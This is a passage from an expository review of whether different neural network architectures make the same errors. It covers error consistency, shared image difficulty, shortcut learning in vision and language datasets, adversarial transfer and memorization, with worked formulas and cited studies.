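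Architectures can differ in accuracy and still make the same errors. *Ten Architectures, One Error* (2026) compared ten architectures, including vision networks and a state-space model, on hyperspectral images, which record many wavelengths of light at every pixel. Each model had to assign every pixel to a class. The best and worst architectures differed by 0.173 in macro-F1, an accuracy score that gives every class equal weight. This gap was eleven times the average variation between random seeds, so architecture clearly affected performance.

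Yet the models often failed on the same pixels. The overlap between two models' errors, measured directly and not with κ, averaged 0.471 across all models and 0.537 among the four strongest. In one run, all ten models misclassified the same 1,779 pixels, and 83% of the resulting wrong answers labeled class 8 as class 15. κ alone could not have shown that the architectures were giving the same wrong answer. The two classes never appeared together in the models' input patches, so the confusion came from similar wavelengths rather than from neighboring pixels.

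*When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026) found a similar overlap in errors on magnified photographs of skin lesions. All the models it tested misclassified the same 823 images, when chance would have produced between zero and three. The paper lists possible causes, including shared training data, similar architectures and images that may be hard for any classifier.

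## Do classifiers agree only because some images are harder than others?

κ rises when some test images are easy for any classifier and others are hard, so two networks can have a high κ even if they have little else in common. Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021) argued in *Trivial or Impossible* that this is the main reason ImageNet classifiers agree.

### Thirteen versions of one network

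Meding and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a small CNN, on ImageNet, then repeated the training with one change at a time. They varied the starting weights, the order of the images, the optimizer, the step size, the length of training and the amount of data. The smallest change was to allow tiny random rounding differences from the graphics cards, and the largest was to replace ResNet-18 with DenseNet-121. Including the original, the 13 versions were all between 66% and 71% accurate.

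κ was about 0.7 whatever they changed. The new architecture reduced agreement no more than the hardware randomness did. The same was true when they started with VGG-11 and replaced it with AlexNet, or started with DenseNet-121 and replaced it with ResNet-50.

The earlier comparison of architectures and datasets lacked this baseline. Two runs of one CNN reach a κ of only about 0.7, so there is little reason to expect two different CNNs to agree more. Betker's claim holds here if it allows two architectures to differ as much as two runs of the same one. But this experiment only compared CNNs with other CNNs.

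*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) replicated an earlier finding that helps explain why rounding differences reduce agreement as much as a new architecture does. Changing a single bit in the starting weights can produce as much disagreement as starting from entirely new weights, although the effect depends on how long training lasts.

All 13 versions were right on the same 48.2% of the 50,000 test images and wrong on the same 14.3%. If every image were equally hard and the networks erred independently, they would all be right on about 0.8% of the images and all wrong on practically none.

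Meding and colleagues then compared 11 deliberately varied models, including a vision transformer, a recurrent network, CLIP, an SWSL model and a ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet. This time allowing one model to differ from the rest, they found that the models classified 46.0% of images correctly and 11.5% incorrectly. Several of the models had different training data, so much of the agreement on ImageNet remains even when the training data differ. A high κ between two networks trained on the same images is therefore not entirely due to their shared training data.

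### How difficulty alone produces agreement

Let d be the probability that a trained network classifies a particular image correctly. It is close to 1 for easy images and close to 0 for hard ones, and its average over all images is the mean accuracy p. Suppose two networks have the same d for every image but otherwise err independently. They are both right on an image with probability d² and both wrong with probability (1 − d)². Averaging the sum of these over all images gives

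c_obs = 1 − 2p(1 − p) + 2·Var(d)

where Var(d) is the variance of d across images. The overlap expected by chance is c_exp = 1 − 2p(1 − p). Putting both into the formula for κ leaves

κ = Var(d) / (p(1 − p))

If all images are equally hard, the variance is 0 and so is κ. If every network gets the same images right and the same images wrong, κ is 1. If d is spread evenly between 0 and 1, κ is 1/3.

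The shares for the 11 very different models show how large this effect can be. Suppose that networks always get 46% of images right, always get 11.5% wrong, and have a 50% chance on the remaining 42.5%:

- Mean accuracy is 0.46 + 0.425 × 0.5 = 0.6725.
- The average of d² is 0.46 + 0.425 × 0.25 ≈ 0.566.
- The variance is 0.566 − 0.6725² ≈ 0.114.
- κ is 0.114 / (0.6725 × 0.3275) ≈ 0.52.

These imaginary networks share no other strategy, yet their κ is about as high as the average κ for a CNN paired with a transformer in the earlier tests on altered images.

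In reality the remaining images also vary in difficulty, which raises κ further. If we use the shares for the ResNet-18 versions and spread d evenly between 0 and 1 on the other images, the formula gives a κ of about 0.72, close to the measured value. The check is rough because an image that all 13 networks get right may still have a d slightly below 1. Meding and colleagues also simulated networks on images whose difficulty followed other patterns, such as many easy images and steadily fewer hard ones. They could reproduce the observed results only with a U-shaped distribution, in which most images are either very easy or very hard.

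For two runs of the same architecture, the formula holds on average because separate seeds make the runs independent. But an average could hide distinct types of network. For example, half the runs might learn one strategy and half another, and the two groups might fail on different images. Every image would then appear moderately hard, even though runs within each group agreed closely.

In his main experiment, Jordan trained a ResNet 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, changing only the seed. One image was classified correctly in 36.2% of runs and another in 60.7%, so if the errors were independent, 21.97% of runs would get both right. The actual figure was 21.83%. Only five pairs of images in the test set deviated from independence by more than 2%. For this architecture, once we know how hard each image is, learning that a network failed on one of them tells us almost nothing about whether it will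 fail on another.

This independence did not hold after short training or on test images from a different distribution than the training images. Runs of one architecture may therefore differ more systematically on sketches or silhouettes than on ordinary photographs.

### What happens without the easy and hard images

To test their explanation, Meding and colleagues removed the images that all the models got right or all got wrong. κ fell, and for many pairs of models it was close to zero. They concluded that the uneven difficulty of ImageNet had been hiding real differences between the models' inductive biases.

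They anticipated the objection that removing images itself lowers κ, and replied that any two models could still agree or disagree on the remaining images. That is true, but they removed only images on which the models agree.

Suppose three models with 50% accuracy answer independently. There are eight equally likely combinations of right and wrong answers. Without "all right" and "all wrong", six remain, and any two models agree in only two of them. Each model is still right half the time, so the overlap expected by chance is 1/2, and

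κ = (1/3 − 1/2) / (1 − 1/2) = −1/3

The models now seem to agree less often than chance would predict, even though their answers are independent. This effect shrinks quickly as models are added, because independent models are then rarely unanimous and the removal deletes few images. For n models with 50% accuracy, κ becomes −1/(2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1), which is −1/7 for four models and about −0.0002 for 13. This artifact alone cannot explain the fall that Meding and colleagues found.

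Real networks are unanimous much more often, however, so removing the unanimous images affects them more. Two ResNet-18 versions with average accuracy and a κ of 0.7 disagree on about 13% of all images. Removing the 62.5% of images on which all versions agree raises their disagreement rate to 34% and lowers κ to about 0.3. A pair with a κ of 0 on the remaining images would still have a κ of about 0.57 on the full test set.

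A more serious problem is that the test cannot distinguish shared difficulty from a shared strategy. Suppose 13 networks all learn the same rule, which determines their answers on 62.5% of the images and is sometimes wrong. They guess independently on the rest. The networks would all agree wherever the rule applied, so removing those images would remove all the evidence of the rule and leave a κ near 0.

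The test shows that many pairs of models have little else in common on the images that the models disagree about. If the models had split by architecture, with CNNs agreeing with CNNs and transformers with transformers, κ would have stayed high within each type.

But low agreement on these images doesn't show that architecture is the cause. Jordan's results suggest that even two runs of the same architecture agree only to the extent that the images still differ in difficulty.

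### Which images networks learn first

Networks also learn images in a similar order. Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2019), in *Let's Agree to Agree*, trained many copies of each architecture. After each of a series of passes through the training data, they recorded the share of copies that classified each image correctly. An image's accessibility score is the average of these shares, so images that the networks learn early have high scores.

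On ImageNet, the scores from two groups of ResNet-50 networks correlated at 0.99. The correlation was 0.97 between ResNet-50 and DenseNet, and 0.87 between ResNet-50 and AlexNet, even though AlexNet's final error rate was 45% and ResNet-50's was 24%. ResNet-50 first learned the images that AlexNet could learn, then learned others. This fits Mania and Sra's finding that a weaker model is rarely right where a stronger one is wrong.

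These correlations compare averages over as many as 27 networks. Averaging cancels much of the random variation between runs, so two individual networks would match less closely.

The order in which networks learn images doesn't depend on the dataset alone. Hacohen and colleagues also trained AdaBoost, which combines many simple classifiers by adding them one at a time, on CIFAR-10. The order in which it learned the images had a correlation of only 0.35 with the networks' order. When they gave AdaBoost features from a trained CNN instead of raw pixels, its accuracy rose sharply but the correlation fell to 0.05. This suggests that the networks share an order partly because they have similar inductive biases, though the comparison is imperfect because adding classifiers isn't quite the same as training for longer.

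On some datasets, networks did not learn the examples in a common order. When Hacohen and colleagues randomly shuffled the labels, even networks with the same architecture learned the examples in different orders. The same happened with artificial images of small striped patches and with points drawn at random from two overlapping clouds.

Meding and colleagues, however, found high error consistency on images of pure noise. Their 100 classes differed only in the strength of the noise, and neighboring classes became harder to separate as the noise grew stronger. The contrast suggests that shared difficulty can arise without natural images, but only when some distinctions in the dataset are much easier to learn than others.

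*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) varied the training data instead of the learner. It compared two training runs, one on a uniform mixture of examples and one on a mixture that followed a power law. The orders in which the two models learned a shared set of validation examples had a correlation of 0.87, though the match was looser for examples learned late. Changing how often each kind of example appeared therefore left much of the order intact, but both mixtures came from the same task.

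### Images that separate architectures

Researchers have proposed many other difficulty scores, such as an example's average loss during training or how often the network goes from classifying it correctly to misclassifying it. *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias* (Kwok, Anand and colleagues, 2024) compared such scores on CIFAR-10, using 40 runs of ResNet-20. A single underlying scale accounted for about 85% of the variation among the scores. Different ways of measuring difficulty therefore largely agree for one architecture, but this doesn't mean that the same images are difficult for different architectures.

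Kwok and colleagues trained several versions of ResNet and VGG, each 20 times, and tested whether each training image's average score differed significantly between models. Only a minority of images had scores that did not depend on the model. Replacing ResNet with VGG significantly changed the scores of more images than making a ResNet deeper did.

For most of the scores, a simple classifier that used only the values for the eight images most sensitive to the choice of model correctly identified every new run as VGG-16 or ResNet-20. The eight least sensitive images gave results no better than chance. The sensitive images also looked harder to Kwok and colleagues.

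This result is compatible with κ hardly changing between architectures. Twenty runs are enough to detect small shifts in difficulty, and a few images out of 50,000 can be enough to identify the architecture while contributing almost nothing to overall agreement. The result is evidence against difficulty being the only reason classifiers agree, but we can learn little from it about how large the effect of architecture is.

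Individual scores are also noisy. When Kwok and colleagues averaged them over two separate sets of five runs, the typical image's rank differed between the sets by 3% to 10% of the full ranking. A difference between one trained VGG and one trained ResNet may therefore be due to their random seeds.

Architectures can also agree on which images are harder without finding them equally hard. *Do Vision Models Develop Human-Like Progressive Difficulty Understanding?* (2025) tested ResNet, ViT and ConvNeXt models on generated images graded easy, medium and hard. The models' confidence generally fell from one level to the next, but their accuracy on the hard images differed considerably. On those that tested color, it was as follows:

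| Architecture | Standard version | CLIP version |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 29% | 29% |
| ViT-B/16 | 31% | 49% |
| ConvNeXt Base | 47% | 37% |

CLIP training was associated with much higher accuracy for the ViT, lower accuracy for ConvNeXt and almost no change for the ResNet. If the CLIP models were trained on comparable data, the effect of the data depended on the architecture.

### Shared difficulty and convergence

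The variance formula assumes that both networks find the same images hard. If two architectures with the same accuracy have their own probabilities, d₁ and d₂, the formula becomes

κ = Cov(d₁, d₂) / (p(1 − p))

where Cov is the covariance, which measures how closely the two sets of probabilities rise and fall together. κ between the architectures can match κ between two runs of each only if d₁ and d₂ are equal for essentially every image.

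Shared difficulty is therefore part of convergence in behavior rather than an alternative to it. At least in Jordan's experiment, independent runs of one network have little in common except which images they find hard, so two architectures can agree as well as two runs of one network only if they find the same images hard. It is still unclear why they do. If any observer would get those images wrong, we learn little from the agreement about the training data or neural networks.

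People seem able to recognize, to some extent, which images are hard for the networks. Meding and colleagues showed nine people pairs of ImageNet images, one that all their networks classified correctly and one that they all misclassified. The participants picked the easier image 81.4% of the time. In a second experiment, people judged what the images contained. The networks averaged 64% accuracy on images with a clear main category and 37% on images without one. They averaged 61% on normally presented objects and 34% on very oddly presented ones.

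*When AI and Experts Agree on Error* tested more directly whether people fail on the same images as networks, rather than whether they can predict the networks' failures. Six dermatologists diagnosed 190 of the skin images that all five of the study's CNN architectures had misclassified, and 80 that all five had classified correctly. The dermatologists' accuracy was 29.6% on the first group and 66.2% on the second. Wrong labels are unlikely to explain the difference, because tissue examination had confirmed most of the labels that the researchers could trace. Some of the images were out of focus.

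ImageNet probably contains fewer images that an expert would get wrong. Label errors explained only a small part of the images that every network got wrong. Ambiguous labels don't seem to explain why networks disagree on other images, either. Four people all gave the same answer on 85% of a sample of 607 images that some networks got right and others got wrong.

Training also affects which images networks find hard. *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* (Saha, He and Khosla, 2026) rotated the internal activations of many networks into a common space and measured how closely the networks agreed on each image. When CNNs differed from one another in how they represented an image, transformers tended to differ from one another on it too. Networks agreed more closely, both internally and in their answers, on typical examples of a category than on cluttered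 or unusual ones. But the agreement scores from untrained networks were largely unrelated to those from trained networks. If the images or the architectures alone had produced this pattern, it should have appeared before training.

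## Do different architectures rely on the same misleading cues?

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but fails when conditions change. If most training photographs of ducks show water, a network can score well by detecting water, but it will probably misclassify a duck on a lawn. In 2021, Geirhos and colleagues suggested that different networks make the same errors because they exploit the same shortcuts. For example, if a CNN and a ViT had both learned to detect water, they would fail on the duck on the lawn.

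Shortcuts could also explain part of the shared difficulty, since an image may be hard because the usual cue is missing or points to the wrong label. The earlier comparisons with Stylized-ImageNet and BagNet-9 mostly fit the hypothesis, but agreement in errors doesn't show which cue the networks used. Identifying the cue requires test items on which different cues point to different labels.

### Where shortcuts come from and why networks learn them

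Shortcuts often come from how people collect data. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) uses a set of chest X-rays in which most images of collapsed lungs also show a chest drain. Drains treat collapsed lungs, so a network that detects drains can score well on this set and still miss collapsed lungs in untreated patients.

Training does little to discourage this. It changes the weights only to reduce errors, and a cue that gives the right label 95% of the time leaves few errors to reduce. Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, describe the trade-off as a problem of compression. The best rule for a dataset is the one with the smallest total of

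bits to describe the rule + bits to describe the labels, given the rule

Suppose the background gives the right label for 95% of bird photographs, while the bird itself always does. Recording which labels the background rule gets wrong takes about 0.29 bits per photograph. If the rule based on the bird takes 10,000 more bits to describe, the background shortcut gives the shorter total description unless the dataset has more than about 35,000 photographs.

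Kasetty and colleagues found that, on a partly artificial benchmark, networks moved from simple shortcuts to more complex features as the amount of data grew, as an ideal compressor would. More data did not always help, because a large dataset can also make a complex but unreliable cue worth learning.

How simple a rule is to describe depends on the language used, and for a network, the architecture is part of that language. A rule about small patches of texture is simple for a CNN, for example, but might not be for every architecture. This account therefore predicts that two architectures will learn the same shortcut only if the same cues are simple for both.

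### Which cue wins when all of them work

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* by training networks on images in which several cues each predicted the label perfectly. For example, every image in the first category might show a large red square, and every image in the second a small green ellipse. A network would get the same training score whether it learned to use color, shape or size.

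The test images contain every combination of the cues, such as a small red square. Scimeca and colleagues scored each network's answers once as if color were the correct cue, once as if shape were, and so on. Each cue has three possible values, so a network that uses only color scores 100% when color is the correct cue and 33.3% when any other cue is.

The researchers compared a ViT, a small CNN called ResNet-20, and a fully connected network, which has no built-in assumptions about the layout of an image. They trained each one ten times from different starting weights. Color scored near 100% in all three architectures, far above any other cue. The ViT and the fully connected network used almost nothing else. ResNet-20 also picked up some information about size, shape and orientation, in that order. When the researchers varied color at random, so that it no longer predicted the label, size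 became the dominant cue.

On photographs of faces labeled by ethnicity, gender and age, all three architectures relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age, though these preferences were weaker here. None of the three attributes fully explained how well the networks classified the training categories, so the networks probably also used at least one unlabeled cue.

To measure how simple each cue was, Scimeca and colleagues looked for the smallest version of ResNet-20 that could learn to classify the images by that cue alone, with less than 1% error on the training set:

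| Cue | Parameters needed |
|---|---|
| Color | 1,200 |
| Size | 4,600 |
| Shape | 17,600 |
| Orientation | more than 273,000 |

This order matches the order of preference. Their explanation is that far more of the weight settings that fit the training data implement a simple rule than a complex one, so training is more likely to end at a simple rule.

These parameter counts come from a CNN, so they measure what is simple for a CNN. A ViT and a fully connected network also relied on color first, which suggests that much of what is simple for one of these architectures is simple for the others. But color on a black background is an extremely easy cue, so this is not a demanding test. Nothing in the data favored one cue over another, so the shared preference for color must come from similar inductive biases in the networks and the way they are trained.

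A change in the architecture can alter this preference. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) describes an experiment on collages of MNIST and CIFAR images, in which either image predicts the label. Networks with the standard ReLU activation function tended to take the shortcut. Networks with specially learned activation functions relied more on one image or the other, depending on the function, but with enough training they still came to rely mainly on the simpler features. This partly supports Betker's condition that networks converge only with enough training, although here they converged on the shortcut.

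### Birds and backgrounds

Waterbirds is a standard test of shortcuts in more realistic images. Its creators cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto other backgrounds, usually water for waterbirds and land for landbirds. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. Researchers report worst-group accuracy, a network's accuracy on the one of the four combinations of bird and background that it handles worst. A network that relies on the background will score badly by this measure.

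Ghosal, Ming and Li (2022), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, compared ViTs with BiT models, which are CNNs based on ResNet. All the networks had first trained on ordinary photographs, a stage called pretraining, before training on Waterbirds. Some had seen ImageNet-1k, the usual version of ImageNet, and others the larger ImageNet-21k, which has 12.8 million images. For a ViT and a CNN of similar size, the worst-group accuracies were:

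| Pretraining data | ViT (22 million parameters) | CNN (24 million parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | 46.7% | 63.5% |
| ImageNet-21k | 85.5% | 75.1% |

More pretraining data helped both architectures, but it helped the ViT far more, which reversed their ranking. A comparison on either pretraining set alone would have been misleading about which architecture relies more on backgrounds. The effect of the data depended on the architecture, so the table also contradicts a simple version of the claim that only data matter. However, the two versions of the ViT also differed in data augmentation (random changes to training images, such as cropping or recoloring), so the comparison does not completely isolate the effect of the data.

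Ghosal and colleagues also pasted each of 11,788 birds onto both a water and a land background. When the largest ViT classified one image in a pair correctly, it gave the other image the same answer 93.9% of the time. The largest CNN did so 92.9% of the time, although its worst-group accuracy was almost nine points lower than the ViT's. By this more direct measure, the two architectures were almost equally sensitive to backgrounds.

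Izmailov and colleagues questioned whether the ViT's advantage came from being a transformer. They trained 78 models on Waterbirds and saw no qualitative difference between CNNs and ViTs. A large ConvNeXt pretrained on the larger version of ImageNet reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.9%, compared with 89.3% for Ghosal and colleagues' best ViT. These two models differ in size and training, so the comparison is not controlled, but it shows that a CNN can nearly match the ViT's result.

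Pretraining had a large effect even when the architecture stayed the same. On Waterbirds, a ResNet-50 with random starting weights was not competitive with pretrained versions. This gap may be due as much to the choice of test as to a general effect of pretraining on shortcuts, because the larger ImageNet's categories include many of the Waterbirds species, and a network already trained to recognize these birds needs the background less.

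Izmailov and colleagues also found that a network can rely on the background even when its internal activations contain the information it needs to recognize the bird. A normally trained ResNet-50 had a worst-group accuracy of 68.8%. This accuracy rose to 91.1% when they retrained only the last layer on images in which the background no longer predicted the bird. The network therefore relied on the background mostly because of how its last layer weighted the available information.

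More recent results also favor pretraining over architecture as the explanation. *Spurious Privacy Leakage in Neural Networks* (Zhang, Pang and Mauw, 2025) criticized Ghosal and colleagues for comparing ViTs that had an elaborate pretraining recipe with CNNs that did not. Zhang and colleagues tested four CNNs and four transformers, each with 20 to 30 million parameters and pretrained on ImageNet-1k, and tuned the training settings of all eight in the same way. Worst-group accuracy ranged from 34% to 52% for the CNNs and from 44% to 52% for the transformers.

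The best CNN and the best transformer were therefore equally good, but ResNet-50 was much worse than newer CNNs. These gaps are too large to be due to random seeds, since Zhang and colleagues averaged each result over 16 seeds. Differences in pretraining probably account for some of the variation, since the transformers ViT and DeiT have the same architecture but different training, and they scored 44% and 51%.

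All eight networks were also between 32 and 47 points less accurate on their worst group than on average. They all relied on the background, to varying degrees.

*Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (2025) also compares one architecture with different pretraining. On Waterbirds and a similar dataset, DINOv2, a self-supervised ViT, did better than all earlier methods designed to resist misleading backgrounds, but the same architecture pretrained on ImageNet did not. The two models differ in both pretraining data and training objective, so the result doesn't show which was responsible.

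### Texture and shape

The cue-conflict images described earlier show whether a network relies more on shape or texture. People mostly go by shape, while CNNs trained on ImageNet tend to go by texture. In their 2021 study of 52 models, Geirhos and colleagues found that vision transformers used shape more than most standard CNNs did, but no model used it as much as people do. As with backgrounds, the architectures shared a bias but differed in how strong it was.

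Networks with the same architecture can also differ greatly in how much they rely on shape. The study included five adversarially trained CNNs, all ResNet-50s, each trained with alterations of a different strength. Each network relied on shape more than those trained with weaker alterations did. The one trained with the strongest alterations relied on shape more than nearly all the other models, including most of the transformers.

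According to Izmailov and colleagues, a 2020 study by Hermann and others found that data augmentation strongly affected texture bias, while architecture and training objective had relatively small effects. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) summarizes the same study more cautiously, saying that data and augmentation can matter as much as architecture.

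Geirhos and colleagues found something similar when they tested SimCLR, a self-supervised method. SimCLR networks classified noisy and low-contrast images unusually well, but so did ordinary supervised networks trained with the same augmentations. The advantage came from the augmentations rather than the training objective.

Whether these results support Betker depends on whether augmentation counts as part of the dataset. It changes the images a network learns from, so one could count it. But two laboratories could download the same dataset, choose different augmentations and end up with networks that rely on different cues.

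### Shortcuts in language data

Language models can learn shortcuts from the habits of the people who write their training examples. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Researchers built two large datasets for this task, SNLI and MultiNLI, by giving crowd workers a premise and asking them to write one hypothesis of each kind.

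*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) showed that the workers' habits often revealed the answer. Workers tended to write contradictions by adding words such as "nobody" or "never". For implied sentences they replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal", and for neutral ones they often added a reason or purpose. Some of these habits may have come from the example in the instructions.

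A simple classifier given only the hypothesis, and so unable to compare it with the premise, chose the right label for 67% of SNLI and about 53% of MultiNLI. Always choosing the most common label would have been right about 35% of the time.

Gururangan and colleagues then divided the test questions into those that this classifier got right ("easy") and those that it got wrong ("hard"), and tested three full models with different designs:

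| Model | SNLI easy | SNLI hard | MultiNLI easy | MultiNLI hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 92.4% | 69.4% | 85.3% | 55.8% |
| ESIM | 92.6% | 71.3% | 86.2% | 59.3% |
| DIIN | 93.4% | 72.7% | 87.6% | 64.1% |

All three models were more than 20 points less accurate on the hard questions. This could mean they relied on the same cues as the simple classifier, but the hard questions may also be harder for other reasons. The models still answered most of them correctly, so they must have used the premise as well.

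*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) also found these cues in examples written by language models, and both a classifier that only counts words and BERT, a transformer, could exploit them. Classifiers trained on one language model's examples worked better on other language models' examples than on SNLI, so the models' writing may share some patterns. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), words such as "not" and "never" were still the main signs of contradiction for a model given only the hypothesis.

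#### A test that the shortcut must fail

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, tested more directly whether different architectures had learned a particular shortcut. In MultiNLI, when all of a hypothesis's words appear in the premise, the premise usually implies the hypothesis. The training set has 2,158 examples that follow this rule and 261 that break it. A model that had learned the rule would wrongly conclude that "The doctor was paid by the actor" implies "The doctor paid the actor".

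McCoy and colleagues wrote a test set called HANS, in which this rule and two narrower versions of it are right half the time and wrong half the time. They trained four very different models on MultiNLI:

- DA ignores word order.
- ESIM is a recurrent network that reads the words in sequence.
- SPINN combines words according to the sentence's grammatical structure.
- BERT is a transformer that had already trained on a large amount of other text.

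All four models almost always predicted that the premise implied the hypothesis. Where the shortcut gave the wrong answer, their accuracy was usually below 10%, compared with 50% for guessing. People made about as many errors when the shortcut was right as when it was wrong, so the models' low accuracy was not simply due to confusing examples.

The architectures did differ somewhat. SPINN did best when the hypothesis was a run of consecutive words from the premise that did not form a grammatical unit, a case where knowing the grammatical structure should help. McCoy and colleagues took this as evidence that MultiNLI contains some information against the shortcut, which SPINN's inductive bias allowed it to use. BERT did best on the other kinds of examples, but its extra training data could explain that.

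To test whether the data were responsible for the shortcut, they added 30,000 examples like those in HANS to the training set, increasing its size by about 8%. The retrained models did very well on HANS, except that DA still failed where the answer depended on word order, which it has no access to. The architecture thus limited which rules a model could learn, and the data largely determined which of those rules it learned.

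When McCoy and colleagues left certain sentence types out of the added examples, BERT handled some of them well but got others completely wrong. It may have replaced the original shortcut with new ones, such as treating any premise in the passive voice as a sign that the hypothesis does not follow.

#### Distracting sentences

In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) tested a larger number of models on SQuAD, a set of questions about paragraphs from Wikipedia. They gave each paragraph an extra sentence that resembled the question but did not answer it. For a question about the city that Nikola Tesla moved to in 1880, for example, the extra sentence might describe someone else moving to another city in another year.

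Jia and Liang tested 16 published models, covering 11 designs, most of them recurrent networks that predate the use of transformers for this task. In this version of the test, they tried several added sentences on each model and kept the one that lowered its score most. The models' average F1 score, which measures how closely the words of an answer match those of the correct one, fell from 75.4 to 36.4.

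A second version better shows whether the models shared a weakness, because it used a sentence chosen at random, without reference to the model. The average score fell to about 47, and every model lost between 20 and 34 points, while people lost only 3.4. Even a logistic regression model, which is much simpler than the neural networks, lost 20 points.

All the models therefore seem to have relied on matching words between the question and the paragraph. Architecture may have affected how strongly they did so. The two versions of Mnemonic Reader scored about six points higher than the other models on the altered paragraphs, which Jia and Liang attributed to a layer that relates distant parts of a paragraph to each other. But we can't tell from average scores whether the same questions fooled all the models.

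### Images altered to fool a network

Adversarial images are a more extreme case. An attacker takes an image that a network classifies correctly and changes its pixels very slightly in the direction that most increases the network's error. The altered image looks the same to a person, but the network misclassifies it. Other networks often misclassify it too, even though the attacker never used them. Geirhos and colleagues note that this transfer fits the idea that different models exploit the same shortcuts.

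In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) traced the effect to the training data. They altered each training image so that a network would misclassify it, for example mistaking a dog for a cat, and then changed its label to match the mistake. To a person, almost all the images in the resulting dataset looked mislabeled. They then trained a network from scratch on this dataset and tested it on ordinary, correctly labeled images.

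The new network classified many of the ordinary images correctly, which it shouldn't have been able to do if the alterations were meaningless quirks of the first network. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that people can't see but that distinguish cats from dogs in ordinary photographs. Two networks trained on the same photographs can both learn these patterns, so an image altered to fool one can fool the other. Ilyas and colleagues also found that the architectures that learned more from such a dataset were easier to fool with images made for the original network.

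Adversarial images transfer less well between CNNs and transformers. Mahmood and colleagues (2021), in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, found that images altered to fool one type did not readily fool the other. The two types can still make similar mistakes on sketches or silhouettes. Adversarial images are tuned to the exact patterns that one network responds to, so another network can share the first one's broad preference for texture or background and still not be fooled.

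## Do different architectures memorize the same training examples?

Shortcuts and adversarial patterns recur across many training images, so a network can learn them as general rules. Some training examples fit no such rule, so a network can label them correctly only by memorizing them. If the dataset alone determines behavior, two architectures trained on the same data should memorize the same examples.

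### A definition for classifiers

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, measure how strongly a training procedure memorizes example i by comparing two probabilities:

mem(i) = P(correct on i after training with i) − P(correct on i after training without i)

Each probability is the share of training runs, with different seeds, in which the network labels the example correctly. Suppose a network correctly labels an ordinary photograph of a bus in 99% of the runs that include the photograph and 97% of those that leave it out. The score is 0.02, because the network learns almost everything it needs from the other bus photographs. For a bus seen from directly above, the figures might be 95% and 10%, for a score of 0.85.

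*Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) calls this quantity "architectural counterfactual memorisation" because it averages over training runs. The quantity describes an architecture and its training procedure, so two individual networks may agree less closely than their architectures' scores do.

Estimating the scores directly would mean retraining many times without each example, which for 50,000 images would take millions of runs. Feldman and Zhang instead trained each model on a random 70% of the data. Out of 4,000 models, about 2,800 are trained on any given image and about 1,200 are not. The difference between the two groups' accuracy on that image estimates its score. The same 4,000 models can be used to estimate every image's score, with a standard error of at most about 0.02. Strictly, these are scores for a dataset 70% as large as the original.

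They used 4,000 models for CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories, and 2,000 for ImageNet. Memorization was common in both. About 32% of ImageNet's training images had memorization scores of at least 0.3, and 36% of CIFAR-100's had scores above 0.25.

### Four CNNs on the same images

Feldman and Zhang also compared architectures on CIFAR-100. They estimated the scores for ResNet-50 twice, and once each for ResNet-18, Inception and DenseNet-100, with 2,000 models per estimate. For each threshold, they took the set of images that scored above it in each architecture and computed the Jaccard similarity of the two sets:

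J = number of images in both sets / number of images in at least one set

J is 1 if the sets are identical and 0 if they share nothing. Feldman and Zhang plot J at every threshold instead of listing the values, and describe the similarity between architectures as high. They suggest that architecture may matter little when accuracy is similar, because the differences between architectures closely followed the differences in their accuracy.

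J has to be compared with the value expected by chance, as does raw agreement in errors. Two unrelated sets that each contained 36% of the images would share 13% of all images and together cover 59%, so J would be about 0.22. J also cannot reach 1 when the sets differ in size. If one architecture memorizes 18,000 images and another memorizes 12,000 of those and no others, J is 0.67.

The two estimates of memorization scores for ResNet-50, which serve as the seed baseline, agreed very closely. All four architectures are CNNs, so the result doesn't show whether a ViT would memorize the same images.

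### Why accurate networks should agree

Most image classifiers learn to label nearly all their training images correctly. The first probability in the definition is then close to 1, so

mem(i) ≈ 1 − P(correct on i after training without i)

The remaining probability is d, the earlier measure of an image's difficulty, here for an image that the network has not trained on. For networks that fit their training data, a memorized image is one that would have been hard as a test image. Two such architectures memorize the same images to the extent that the same images are hard for both, so Feldman and Zhang's result is largely the same agreement on difficulty, applied to training images.

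This also explains why their differences followed accuracy. If a network fits all its training images, its average memorization score is about one minus its test accuracy, so a less accurate architecture must have a higher average. ResNet-50 models trained on 70% of CIFAR-100 had a test accuracy of 72.3%, which implies an average score of about 0.28.

Mislabeled images are the clearest case of different architectures memorizing the same examples. If someone has labeled a photo of a dog "cat", almost any network trained without that photo will answer "dog". A network of any architecture that answers "cat" after training on the photo must have memorized the label.

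Feldman's long tail theory offers an explanation for why an accurate network would fit such images at all. Many categories contain rare kinds of examples, such as buses seen from above. A network may see only one example of a rare kind in training, and it has to memorize that example to recognize similar test images. But it can't distinguish a rare, correctly labeled example from a mislabeled one, so it has to memorize both.

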